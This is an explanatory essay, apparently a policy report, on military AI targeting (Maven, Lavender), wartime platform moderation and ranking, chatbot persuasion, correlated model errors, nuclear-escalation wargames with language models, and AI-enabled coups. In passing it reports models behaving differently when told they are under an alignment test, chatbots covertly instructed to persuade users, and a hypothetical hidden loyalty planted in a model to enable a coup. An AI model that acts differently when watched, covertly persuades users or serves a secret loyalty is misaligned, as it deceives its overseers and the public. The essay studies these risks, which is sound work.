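CSIS credits Maven with helping the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, ten times what was possible before Maven. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the total reached 13,000 within a month. A commentary, *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), puts the total at 13,500 strikes and links Maven to almost all of them.

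A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but officers may have had longer to review each one, because many people were working at once and planners had probably chosen many of the first day's targets well in advance. Minab is a reason not to be too reassured by this, because the school had been in the same place for years and anyone with a recent satellite picture could have checked it.

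Tillipman cites reports that Claude proposed targets, but the New York Times reported that it does not directly create targets and instead works with Maven to identify "points of interest" for intelligence officers. The difference may be smaller than it looks, since a point of interest can become a target once an officer accepts it. The Brennan Center also says the military was using Claude to simulate battlefield scenarios. None of these accounts links Claude to the choice of the school.

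So Claude was part of the process, but how much it mattered is unclear. The only public number on what language models add comes from an anonymous official whom CSIS quotes second-hand. The official said the models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. This number doesn't measure how often the models are wrong.

### What is reported about Gaza?

Reports on Israel's war in Gaza describe real settings like those in the invented example, although the Israeli military disputes these reports. In April 2024, +972 and Local Call, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, described a system called Lavender that scored Gaza's residents on how likely they were to belong to an armed group. At its peak, it had marked as many as 37,000 people. One officer said the number kept changing because it depended on the army's threshold for counting someone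 as a Hamas operative.

According to the same report, the army checked a sample of names, found about 90 percent of them correct, and then approved wide use of the lists. At that rate, about 3,700 of 37,000 people would have been on the lists by mistake. One officer recalled spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. Others said that early in the war the army would accept 15 or 20 civilian deaths to kill one junior fighter.

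The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence. It said analysts examine each target independently and officers assess the expected civilian harm of each strike.

The six officers' accounts are hard to dismiss because they describe the same practices, but the officers were anonymous, and outsiders can't check the sample behind the 90 percent figure. The Brennan Center, summarising media investigations, writes that Israeli analysts did not sufficiently corroborate AI-recommended targets, partly because they were under immense pressure to approve them quickly. The military's denial mostly concerns the software's purpose and the procedures analysts were required to follow. It could be accurate about those procedures even if analysts often skipped them.

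If the reports are right, the army made the most harmful choices. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list the Israeli military as Lavender's developer, so no outside company appears to have set the system's threshold. An army also decides separately from any software how many civilian deaths it will accept. Even a perfectly accurate list would have led to many civilian deaths if officers bombed the people on it at home with their families. This is a reason not to blame suppliers for everything, but it still leaves these decisions to a few people.

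### More careful strikes, or just more of them?

The claim that these systems protect civilians is plausible, because software can give people more time to analyse each target. CSIS argues that Maven speeds up decisions without loss of rigour. It quotes Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, as saying that teams used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. At that ratio, a target that took ten hours would get 18 minutes of analysis. If software gathered the data almost instantly, the team could spend all ten hours analysing one target, or 18 minutes on each of 33 targets.

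Commanders decide how to use that time, and the available evidence suggests that they have mostly chosen more targets. CSIS cites an assessment of exercises in which a cell of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of an Iraq War cell with more than 2,000. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* describes the ambition to probe that many every hour. At that rate, a team of 20 would have 72 seconds of one person's time for each target. The smaller cell also has roughly 2,000 fewer people who might notice a mistake.

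Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute calls speed "a cover for indiscriminate targeting" because she considers the models so inaccurate. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment is less critical of the software. He told O'Connor that the systems are meant to generate as many valuable targets as possible, and that leaders have confused the pace and scale of strikes with victory. The war was still going on in late November, nearly nine months after it began.

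The best attempt to measure the effect on civilians is Shabibi's work on Somalia, where the American military introduced Maven in December 2017. Shabibi found that civilian harm rose afterwards, with no evidence that Maven had reduced it. But President Trump had loosened the rules for strikes there earlier that year, which alone could explain much of the increase, and the military keeps secret which strikes used Maven. This evidence is a good reason to doubt confident claims that AI has made strikes safer, but it can't show that AI made them more dangerous.

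Total harm depends on the number of strikes as well as the care taken over each one. If the pace rises tenfold, the average harm per strike has to fall by 90 percent to keep the total the same. A faster campaign might still save lives if it ended a war sooner, but Iran is not an encouraging example. There is strong evidence that AI has increased the pace of strikes, but almost none that it has reduced the harm each one does.

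Some uses of the software look worthwhile. A program that compared every old database entry with a recent image might well have flagged the school in Minab, and Central Command's new checks may be attempting something similar. Using AI this way removes targets from a list, so it is unlikely to raise the number of strikes.

To find out whether these systems help or hurt civilians, outsiders would need to know which strikes used them, how often they raised false alarms, what the thresholds were, and how often officers rejected a recommendation. None of this is public for Maven. Even if the thresholds have to stay secret, the Pentagon could probably disclose whether officers reject 3 percent of recommendations or 30, which would help outsiders a good deal in judging whether officers' approval is a real check.

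### What can a wrongly targeted person find out?

Someone who is listed by mistake but never attacked will probably never know. A survivor of a strike can sometimes work out which country was responsible, as investigators did in Minab from video and missile fragments. But the survivor would need records that the military keeps secret to learn who approved the target, whether software had flagged it, and with what score. The supplier may also treat some of this information as a trade secret.

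Barakat gave his account to the American broadcaster NPR in 2019. The military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review, opened after NPR investigated. Maven's part in the attack became public only in 2026, in a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. Until then, Barakat could not have complained about the software, because he had no way of knowing it was involved.

Civilian survivors can ask the American military for money, but it doesn't have to pay, and the main American laws on claims against the government exclude harm from combat. Suing the supplier is not much easier. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes, which carried the Aegis computerised air-defence system, shot down an Iranian airliner that its crew had mistaken for a fighter jet, killing all 290 people aboard. The victims' families sued the United States and companies that had helped build Aegis. A federal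 appeals court dismissed both sets of claims in 1992 because they arose from combat. A court might treat a company differently if it had misled the military about its product, but a plaintiff would need inside evidence to show that.

Individual officers could be punished, which is a form of redress, although it does not compensate victims. Just Security considers dereliction of duty, an offence under American military law, the most realistic charge over Minab. A prosecutor would have to show that a particular person knew, or should have known, of a duty to check the target and neglected it, but would not have to prove that anyone meant to hit a school. The charge applies only to uniformed service members, so it would not cover a civilian analyst who left a record out of date or an engineer who chose a threshold. It may also be impossible to attribute a mistake to one person when so many people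 contributed to it.

A war-crimes case would be harder. The UN mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed war crimes, and concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact. Before that report, Just Security argued that an error based on an old database entry would fall well short of the intent that the International Criminal Court's statute requires. The two views are closer than they seem, because officers can deliberately aim at a building without knowing that it is a school. The unpublished investigation is most likely to show what they knew. In any case, neither the United States nor Iran has joined the court.

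The Korea Times' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026) reports that the mission called for "full reparations to victims". Its findings are not binding, and the American government had not answered the mission's June requests for information and meetings.

Iran could seek compensation on behalf of the families, as it did after the airliner. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' relatives, without admitting liability, to settle Iran's case at the International Court of Justice. Iran had relied partly on civil aviation treaties, which would not apply to a school. It had also relied on a 1955 friendship treaty between the two countries, but the United States withdrew from it in 2018.

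## Who decides what information spreads in wartime?

Video helped investigators work out whose missiles hit the school in Minab. Such footage usually reaches the public through social media, where a company's software determines who sees it and how soon. Governments can ask the company to remove it, and a military can post its own material under false names. People now also ask chatbots about wars, and a chatbot's maker can change how it answers.

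### How a feed ranks posts

A social media feed starts by gathering recent posts, both from accounts the user follows and from others that might interest them. A model then predicts how likely the user is to react to each post in various ways, such as liking it or replying. The software multiplies each prediction by a weight, adds up the results and sorts the posts by score:

score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a reply × chance of a reply) + …

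Suppose post A is a disputed claim about an air strike and post B is a map of open shelters. The model gives A a 5 percent chance of a like and a 1 percent chance of a reply. It gives B an 8 percent chance of a like and a 0.2 percent chance of a reply.

| Weights | Post A | Post B | Shown first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reply counts ten times as much as a like | 0.05 + 10 × 0.01 = 0.15 | 0.08 + 10 × 0.002 = 0.10 | A |
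| A reply counts the same as a like | 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.06 | 0.08 + 0.002 = 0.082 | B |

The disputed claim and the map swap places in the ranking when a reply is worth 3.75 likes, so an engineer can put the claim above the map by changing that one number. Nothing in the formula measures whether a post is true.

Social media platforms can weight some reactions much more heavily than others when ranking posts. Twitter, now X, published much of its ranking code in 2023, and in it a predicted reply counted 27 times as much as a predicted like. Facebook once counted an angry reaction as five likes, according to internal documents that the Washington Post reported on in 2021. When the company cut that weight to zero in 2020, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation and less graphic violence. In wartime, such a change could limit misinformation but also limit the spread of graphic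 footage that may be evidence, such as video of a bombed street.

Companies mostly choose weights to keep people using the service, but a ranker can be designed for other purposes. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), a field experiment with 9,386 adult social media users, tested five alternative rankers during 2024. Four were meant to reduce political polarisation and one to improve people's knowledge of the news.

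### Can ranking change what people think about a war?

The best evidence that it can comes from Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*. In the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned active American users of X to either its algorithmic feed or its chronological one, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first, and paid them to use that feed for about seven weeks. In total, 4,965 people completed the final survey.

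About a quarter of the participants used the chronological feed before the experiment. Among them, those who switched to the algorithmic feed were 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively than those who stayed on the chronological feed. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 2 to 13 points, so the true effect could be small or large. The answers of those who switched also moved modestly towards the Kremlin's position on the war as a whole, by 0.12 standard deviations.

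Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithm showed people 58 percent fewer posts from news organisations and 27 percent more from political activists. It also favoured conservative posts. Users who switched to it began following conservative activists, whose posts would then appear in their chronological feeds too.

If the algorithm has already changed whom people follow, turning it off comes too late, which may explain why people who switched it off did not change their views. It could also explain why a large study of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 American election found no political effect from replacing the algorithm with a chronological feed, a result many readers found reassuring. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge another possibility, that people who choose a chronological feed differ from everyone else in ways the surveys missed.

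The experiment doesn't show that Musk set out to turn Americans against Zelensky. It took place about a year before he endorsed Donald Trump, and earlier research had found that Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing posts in 2016, long before he bought the company. A feed can apparently shift opinion about a war without anyone intending it to. The shift could still matter to Ukrainians because Congress votes on their military aid, although nobody has traced a vote to X's ranking.

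Hammond-Errey argues that technology companies can influence decisions about war partly through public opinion. Her claim about public opinion now has better support than Russian beliefs about MH17 gave it. But that support comes from one experiment, on one platform in one country, and the change seems to have come mostly from Republicans and independents. X has also changed its software since then.

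### What Meta removed in May 2021

Companies also remove posts or hide them from searches. The most thorough outside account of this in wartime examines Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, during the fighting between Israel and Hamas in May 2021. Palestinians complained that their posts were disappearing. Meta's Oversight Board, a body the company created to review its moderation, called for an independent investigation, and Meta hired the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility (BSR) to carry one out.

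BSR reported in September 2022 that Meta's actions appeared to have harmed Palestinians' freedom of expression and political participation, and therefore their ability to share what was happening to them. Relative to the number of users, Meta had wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content, and it had more often left up Hebrew posts that broke its rules. One reason was that Meta had software to detect hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew.

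In another case, a worker at a contractor copied terms from a US Treasury sanctions list that named the Al-Aqsa Martyrs' Brigades, an armed group, and added #AlAqsa to a list of blocked hashtags. The block hid posts about the Al-Aqsa mosque in Jerusalem from searches the same month that Israeli police raided the mosque, when people were using the hashtag to follow the news.

BSR found no evidence that Meta intended to favour either side. Meta paid for the review, which might have made BSR gentler, but it also gave BSR access to internal data that no critic had. The findings are therefore hard to dismiss as activism. Meta later introduced a Hebrew classifier.

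Meta can also change its rules for a particular war. In March 2022, Reuters reported that Meta was temporarily letting users in some countries call for violence against Russian soldiers invading Ukraine, which its rules normally forbade. There is a good argument for letting people under attack speak angrily about their attackers. But Meta made that decision internally, and it had not made a similar exception for Palestinians the year before.

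### What governments ask platforms to do

Governments can restrict wartime information openly, by law. In March 2022 the European Union banned broadcasting and online distribution of the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik in its member states. The EU published the regulation, and RT's French branch challenged it in the EU's General Court, which upheld it that July. People can reasonably disagree about the ban, but they know its terms and who imposed it.

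Israel has relied more on requests. A cyber unit in its State Attorney's Office flags posts to platforms, which decide whether the posts break their own rules. According to Human Rights Watch's *Meta's Broken Promises* (2023), the unit sent 9,500 requests in about five weeks after Hamas attacked Israel on October 7, 2023. Sixty percent went to Meta, and an Israeli official said platforms complied with 94 percent of the requests.

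A high compliance rate has at least two possible explanations. Many requests may have concerned material that any platform would remove, such as Hamas's footage of its killings. Or the companies may have given a government's requests too little scrutiny. Outsiders can't tell which, because nobody has published the requests. Affected users usually don't learn that a government was involved, so they have little chance to challenge the request.

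Human Rights Watch also examined 1,050 cases in which Meta removed or suppressed posts about the war that October and November. All but one involved peaceful support for Palestinians. Human Rights Watch had asked the public to send in examples, so the proportion is weak evidence about Meta's decisions overall, but more than a thousand cases of wrongful removal or suppression are worrying even without a comparison group.

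### Militaries that post under false names

In June 2024 Reuters revealed that the US military had run a secret campaign against Chinese COVID-19 vaccines from the spring of 2020 until mid-2021. Reuters found at least 300 accounts on X that matched former officials' descriptions of the operation. They posed as Filipinos and disparaged Chinese masks, test kits and the Sinovac vaccine, the first one available in the Philippines. The military later suggested to Muslims in Central Asia and the Middle East that Chinese vaccines contained pork gelatin and were therefore forbidden.

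The case is unusually well documented and involved the same kind of decision as a wartime campaign, although the United States was not at war with China or the Philippines. According to Reuters, commanders wanted to counter Chinese influence, including Beijing's suggestion that an American had brought the virus to China. They went ahead despite objections from senior American diplomats in the region. Ordinary Filipinos faced the health risk without knowing a foreign military was behind the posts.

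Nobody has measured how many people turned down a vaccine because of the campaign. Vaccination in the Philippines was slow, but a 2017 scandal over a dengue vaccine had already damaged public trust there. A Pentagon spokesperson defended the use of social media to counter foreign propaganda about the United States.

Other evidence suggests that such operations often fail. In 2022 the research company Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory studied a network of fake accounts that promoted American interests in Central Asia and the Middle East, partly by criticising Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Meta later linked the network to people associated with the US military. The network's average post on Twitter received 0.49 likes and 0.02 retweets. A ranking system that rewards predicted reactions would show such posts to few people.

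Platforms have sometimes helped, or at least tolerated, these operations. In December 2022, The Intercept reported on internal emails showing that in 2017 Twitter had protected a set of Arabic-language accounts run by Central Command from being flagged as spam. Some of those accounts later hid their link to the military. Reuters reported that Facebook identified the military's fake accounts in 2020 and complained to the Pentagon, which asked it not to remove them because many were for counterterrorism. The military promised to stop posting about COVID-19, but some of the accounts stayed up.

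### How persuasive are chatbots?

Labour used to limit these operations, because somebody had to write the posts and answer replies. A language model can do both cheaply. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested how well models persuade people willing to talk. Participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either an AI or a human persuader, and then rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had researched the issues in advance and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000.

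The debaters moved people 8.3 points more than a chat about a non-political subject did, and the AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters. The AI's advantage seems to have come mainly from how much it wrote. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. An AI made to write as briefly and slowly as a person did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, which is worrying for anyone trying to follow a war.

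Among participants whom the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's advantage over no persuasion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) got a very different result when they studied everyday chatbot use in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built their own chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it. After four weeks of normal use, they secretly instructed some participants' chatbots to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point of support for a specific proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month. In a separate group, one openly persuasive conversation moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, equivalent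 to 21 percentage points of support for the same proposal.

The two studies agree that a chatbot can change someone's mind in a long conversation on one subject. Their point figures aren't comparable, because Hackenburg and colleagues measured average movement on a scale, while the 21-point figure is based on people who changed sides. The studies differ because the second also measured how often such conversations happen and how strong they are.

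Velez and colleagues' figures make it possible to separate the two causes. The secret instruction raised the share of people who heard the chatbot's argument at least once by 51 percentage points. Dividing the average effect of 0.034 standard deviations by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 on the people it reached, so the argument's rarity roughly halved the effect. People who heard the argument still moved only about a fifth as far as those who had the open conversation, probably because a chatbot says much less in a passing remark. The sentences mentioning basic income came to a median of 54 words per conversation, against 212 in the open one. The effect may also have faded, since people seemed to move about twice as far if the chatbot had an opportunity to make such a remark in the day before the final survey.

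Questions about the war in Iran were even less common than those about economics, making up 0.7 percent of conversations on the platform, although the United States was fighting in the war at the time. At that rate, someone who has ten conversations a week would discuss the war about once every 14 weeks. Participants who used the altered chatbot were more likely to call it biased and less willing to keep using it, so a company that altered its chatbot more heavily would risk losing customers.

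A secret instruction to a popular chatbot therefore looks like a weak propaganda tool, although a one-point effect could matter in a close vote. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, goes further and argues that there is no evidence that AI persuasion works outside studies. The argument is a fair challenge to people who expected mass manipulation by now, but it is weaker for covert military campaigns, because their sponsors work hard to hide them.

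Neither experiment tested what happens when people ask a chatbot for facts, which may matter most in a war. Someone who asks who bombed a school may accept the answer without checking it. Velez and colleagues recall that in May 2025 Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about unrelated subjects. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions. People noticed the claims because they were out of place, but a slanted answer to a question about the war would be harder to spot.

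### Do the same companies shape targeting and information?

Several of the companies that sell AI or computing to militaries also run, or partly own, services that influence what the public sees.

| Company | Service the public uses | Military work |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Search, YouTube | AI models for the Pentagon, Israel's Nimbus cloud contract |
| SpaceX | X, Grok | Starlink, Grok on classified networks |
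| OpenAI | ChatGPT | AI models on classified networks |
| Meta | Facebook, Instagram | Llama models for US security agencies, military headsets with the arms company Anduril |
| Oracle | 15 percent of TikTok's American business | Pentagon cloud services |
| Palantir | None | Maven |

SpaceX, which now owns both X and xAI, most closely combines military technology, social media and AI. The ranking code that X published in January 2026 uses a model adapted from an early version of xAI's Grok. In principle, one owner could influence how a war is fought, what people see of it and how a chatbot explains it.

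The US military and technology companies also have personal links. In June 2025 the US Army commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in its Reserve: Shyam Sankar of Palantir; Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer; Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer; and Bob McGrew, a former head of research at OpenAI. They joined a new unit, Detachment 201, as part-time technology advisers.

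The ownership, contracts and commissions are public, but no public evidence shows that any company has changed its ranking or moderation to please a military customer or because of a commission. The suspicion remains that these ties affect what people see, for example that Meta would go easier on the military's posts because one of its senior executives is an officer. The known favours from Twitter and Facebook date from 2017 and 2020, before Musk bought Twitter and before the Army commissioned Bosworth. Companies may defer to their own country's military for other reasons, such as a shared interest in stopping terrorism.

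A conflict of interest can exist before anyone acts on it. Bosworth owes duties to an army that has used fake accounts on the services of his company, Meta, and Meta's moderators may have to decide what to do about future ones. A published rule keeping the executives away from such decisions would place little burden on the Army.

The overlap is also far from complete. Palantir, the company that matters most to targeting, runs no social network. Telegram has no known Pentagon contract, yet 72 percent of Ukrainians used it for news, according to a 2023 survey for Internews and USAID. Its channels mostly show posts in chronological order, so ranking matters less there.

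Control is also divided differently, with defence ministries making the most important choices about targets and companies making most of the choices about feeds, which advertisers largely pay for. A government that wants to change a feed usually has to pass a law, make a request or post under false names. A few companies have both kinds of power, but the evidence so far shows only that the two share capacity, not that decisions about them are made together.

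### What Europe's Digital Services Act lets outsiders see

Feeds are more open to outside scrutiny than targeting software, and the European Union's Digital Services Act is a major reason. The Act has special rules for services that reach about 10 percent of the EU's population each month (Peers, *Digital Services Act*, 2026). These services must assess the risks their systems create, including to public debate and public security, and take steps to reduce them. They must also undergo independent audits, give researchers access to data and offer at least one feed that doesn't rely on profiling the user. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover. In August 2026 it added ChatGPT, as a search engine, to the list of services covered by these rules.

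The law also lets the Commission require platforms to respond to a crisis, which could include a war. This is another way for a government to influence what people see, but unlike Israel's cyber unit, the Commission has to publish its decision.

The case against X is the main test so far of how the Digital Services Act is enforced. The Commission opened it in December 2023, partly because of illegal posts that spread after Hamas's attack. Almost two years later it issued its first fine under the law, €120 million, for transparency failures rather than for those posts. The failures included misleading blue checkmarks (Bellissens, 2026, *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*) and a poor public record of advertisements. The fine also included €40 million for obstructing researchers (Bekavac and Palmieri, 2026, *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes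 on Data Access*).

The EU decision on researchers' access to data could be valuable in a war. Platforms may not charge prices that restrict research, reject researchers because of where they are based, or use contracts to ban them from collecting public posts automatically, according to dig.watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA*. Gauthier and colleagues worked without X's help, so they had to pay participants to record their own feeds. Better access to public posts would make it easier to check whether a military's fake accounts were spreading, though it would not reveal what each user saw.

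EU enforcement against X has been slow, however. In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan for improving its advertising record and researcher access, although a board of national regulators had found the plan inadequate overall, MLex reported in *X’s action plan to remedy DSA breaches accepted by EU Commission* (2026). If X carries out the plan within the six months allowed, the fixes will arrive about three years after the case began, longer than many wars last. X has also gone to court to overturn the fine, and in September the US Justice Department applied to support it, Cook and Chan (2026) reported in *EU vows to defend its stand against X*. A European regulator that takes on an American platform may therefore end up in a dispute with the US government.

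Companies also have some freedom to choose which risks they examine. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) found that X's three annual risk reports never mentioned Grok, even though the chatbot is built into the platform. Users later made Grok produce at least 23,000 sexualised images of children. An auditor who relied on X's own list of risks could have missed Grok entirely, and could miss its answers about a war for the same reason.

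The European Commission has started to examine how platforms rank content. In November 2026 it preliminarily found that TikTok had broken the law by repeatedly recommending similar videos to vulnerable people (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*). That case concerns mental health and body image, but the same legal duties cover risks to public debate, so the Commission could also ask how a feed treats news of a war. Proving harm would probably be harder than with videos about self-image.

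The law's biggest limit for people in a war zone is that it only requires platforms to study risks in the European Union and only gives rights of appeal to users there. A Palestinian in Gaza whose post disappears has no such right. Researchers could use the law to study whether X's feed misleads Europeans about an air strike on Iran, but they would have a much weaker claim to data on whether it misleads Iranians.

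## Are a few deciders more dangerous than many?

At worst, leaving military AI to a few deciders could contribute to a catastrophe, such as an unintended war or the overthrow of a government. This could happen if several armies rely on software with the same fault, if leaders take advice from models that favour escalation, or if AI lets a small group seize power. But spreading the technology more widely is also dangerous, because any new owner might use it rashly.

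### When every system is wrong at once

Suppose five allied armies each have a system that warns of missile attacks, and each system wrongly reports an attack in 2 percent of tense situations. If the errors are independent, the chance that all five are wrong together is

0.02⁵ = 0.0000000032

or about three in a billion. If all five rest on one flawed model, they may fail in the same situations, and the chance approaches 2 percent. Even a little sharing makes a big difference. If a tenth of each system's errors come from a common flaw, all five err together about 0.2 percent of the time, more than 600,000 times as often as independent systems would.

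The five armies receive an average of 0.1 false alarms per tense situation whether or not they share a model. But if they share one, the alarms arrive at the same time, so no ally can report that its own screen is clear. This hardly matters for some decisions, since five mistaken strikes in a year may kill as many people as five in a day. But five simultaneous warnings of a missile attack could start a war that a single warning would not.

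Models from different companies are less independent than they look. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with a third if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared somewhat more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A military that buys the best model from each of several suppliers may therefore get models that make many of the same mistakes.

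Voting among models may not help either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right 84.3 percent of the time, while the best single model scored 90.5 percent. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the others often outvoted it.

If several models estimate a quantity and someone averages their answers, a standard formula gives the number of independent estimates that would be equally useful:

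effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here *n* is the number of estimates and *r* is the correlation between their errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.91 between repeated answers from one small model and 0.59 between answers from different ones. At those correlations, five copies of one model are equivalent to about 1.1 independent estimates, five different models to about 1.5, and thirty different models to fewer than two. Buying from several suppliers therefore helps, but much less than it would if their models' errors were independent.

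Shared errors are also harder to notice. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) points out that when models all give the same wrong answer, their agreement looks like confirmation, whereas different wrong answers would show that something has failed.

These findings have limits. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) shows that whether models agree "too much" depends on the choice of baseline, models and questions. Random guessing is a low baseline, since people also fall for tempting wrong answers, and intelligence analysts who trained together may share blind spots. None of these tests used military data.

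Different models can also fail together when they receive the same bad information. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) simulated a financial market with AI traders and found that more capable models behaved more alike. This made the market safer when their shared reasoning was right and riskier when they all received the same misinformation. The record on the school in Minab, for example, was outdated, so five models from five companies would all have read the same wrong label, and a second source of data would have helped more than a second AI supplier.

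### Do language models escalate crises?

If a few models advise many governments, one model's tendency to favour force could affect several governments, perhaps on both sides of a crisis. Researchers have tested for this tendency by having models play a leader or adviser in an imaginary confrontation.

*Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) reports an experiment in which 20 models each played a leader deciding whether to launch a full-scale war and rated their willingness from 0 to 100. The scenarios varied five facts, including the chance of success and the number of civilian victims. The average rating fell from 20.7 to 7.3 when Chupilkin added one sentence telling the models that this was a test of their alignment with human values, and every model's average went down. The chance of success had the largest effect on 17 of the models before the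 sentence was added, but civilian victims had the largest effect on 12 afterwards. A model that seems peaceful in a safety test may therefore give different advice in a command post.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), from CSIS and the AI company Scale AI, is the largest recent study. It collected 380,560 answers from eight American and Chinese models to 151 scenarios. In 76 of the scenarios, a nuclear-armed state had to choose between not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons. Every model chose nuclear use in under 2 percent of its answers and nuclear threats in 8 to 22 percent, depending on the model. The models chose a nuclear option more often when advising North Korea (31 percent) than when advising the United States (10 percent), which might reflect real differences in strategy rather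 than bias.

In a study by Jensen and colleagues, models differed more on escalation than on any other subject, so a ministry that chooses a supplier may also be choosing how readily its software suggests a nuclear threat. The researchers asked each model every question five times, and all five answers matched for only 43 percent of the escalation questions. In 24 percent of cases, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and not in others, so an officer who asked only once would not see the inconsistency.

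Kenneth Payne of King's College London got much more alarming results in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), which had three models play rival leaders in 21 nuclear crises. On each turn, both sides declared an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match it. The possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was mostly restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply when it was losing and a deadline was near.

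Three games included all-out nuclear war, but a model deliberately chose it in only one. In the other two, a rule that simulated accidents turned a lesser nuclear move into all-out nuclear war.

Payne's 95 percent is a share of whole games, while the under 2 percent in Jensen and colleagues' study is a share of single answers, so the figures are closer than they appear. Payne's games lasted 329 turns in all, or about 31 decisions per game. If each decision had an independent 2 percent chance of nuclear use, about 47 percent of games would include it (1 − 0.98³¹). Payne's game setup probably explains much of the remaining gap.

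League and Dawson's *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026) gives some support to that explanation. The two analysts work at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, and ran a game about a border dispute. The AI players found ways to avoid war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only after the analysts told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran only a few games and let the players write their own moves instead of choosing from a list, so they can't say which difference from Payne's design mattered.

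The language of the game may also matter. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), an older study with a different design, had models run eight imaginary nations for 14 simulated days. All five models showed some form of escalation, often through arms races and in rare cases through the use of nuclear weapons. The studies differ too much to show whether newer models are more or less aggressive.

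Simulated crises may not predict real ones. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that these games provide evidence about language models, not about the people who would decide on a nuclear war. They suspect that models escalate because their training texts contain much more about threats and resolve than about how to accept defeat. This is a strong objection to using the games to predict what a president would do, but a weaker one to using them to study what a model might advise. Payne told Axios, in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), that nobody is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos, but that models already advise human strategists.

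The experiments don't show how often a real leader would follow such advice. *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts* (Matlin, 2026) sensibly argues that wargames can expose a model's failures but can't establish that it is safe to rely on. The experiments give governments good reason not to trust a model's recommendation in a nuclear crisis, but they are much weaker evidence about the effects of concentration. A few widely used models would spread a bad tendency further, but testers would also have fewer models to examine, and a supplier could correct the fault for every customer at once.

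### Could AI let a few people seize power?

Rulers depend on other people, and anyone who wants to overthrow a government usually has to persuade many soldiers and officials to take part, or at least to stand aside. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow tried to remove the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, but elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament building and the coup collapsed within days.

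Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that AI could remove a leader's need for cooperation from soldiers and officials. They mean systems that outperform the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber attack. If such systems could do the work of soldiers and officials, a leader could replace people who might refuse an order with software loyal to the leader alone. A developer might also hide a secret loyalty in a model that appears to serve its customer. And if only a few people had access to the most capable systems, everyone else would find it hard to resist those people. Davidson and his colleagues consider heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies the most likely plotters, and think a coup could happen even in an established democracy.

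The danger of a coup using AI depends more directly on concentration than shared error or escalation does, because the plot works only if few people control the systems. It also has the least evidence behind it, since no such coup is known to have happened.

One weakness in this argument is that plans and code alone can't hold a city. A plotter would need many armed drones or robots, and people to make, fuel and repair them. AI might therefore reduce the number of accomplices a coup requires long before it removes the need for them. That is still a serious danger, because a plot involving 50 people is easier to hide than one involving 5,000.

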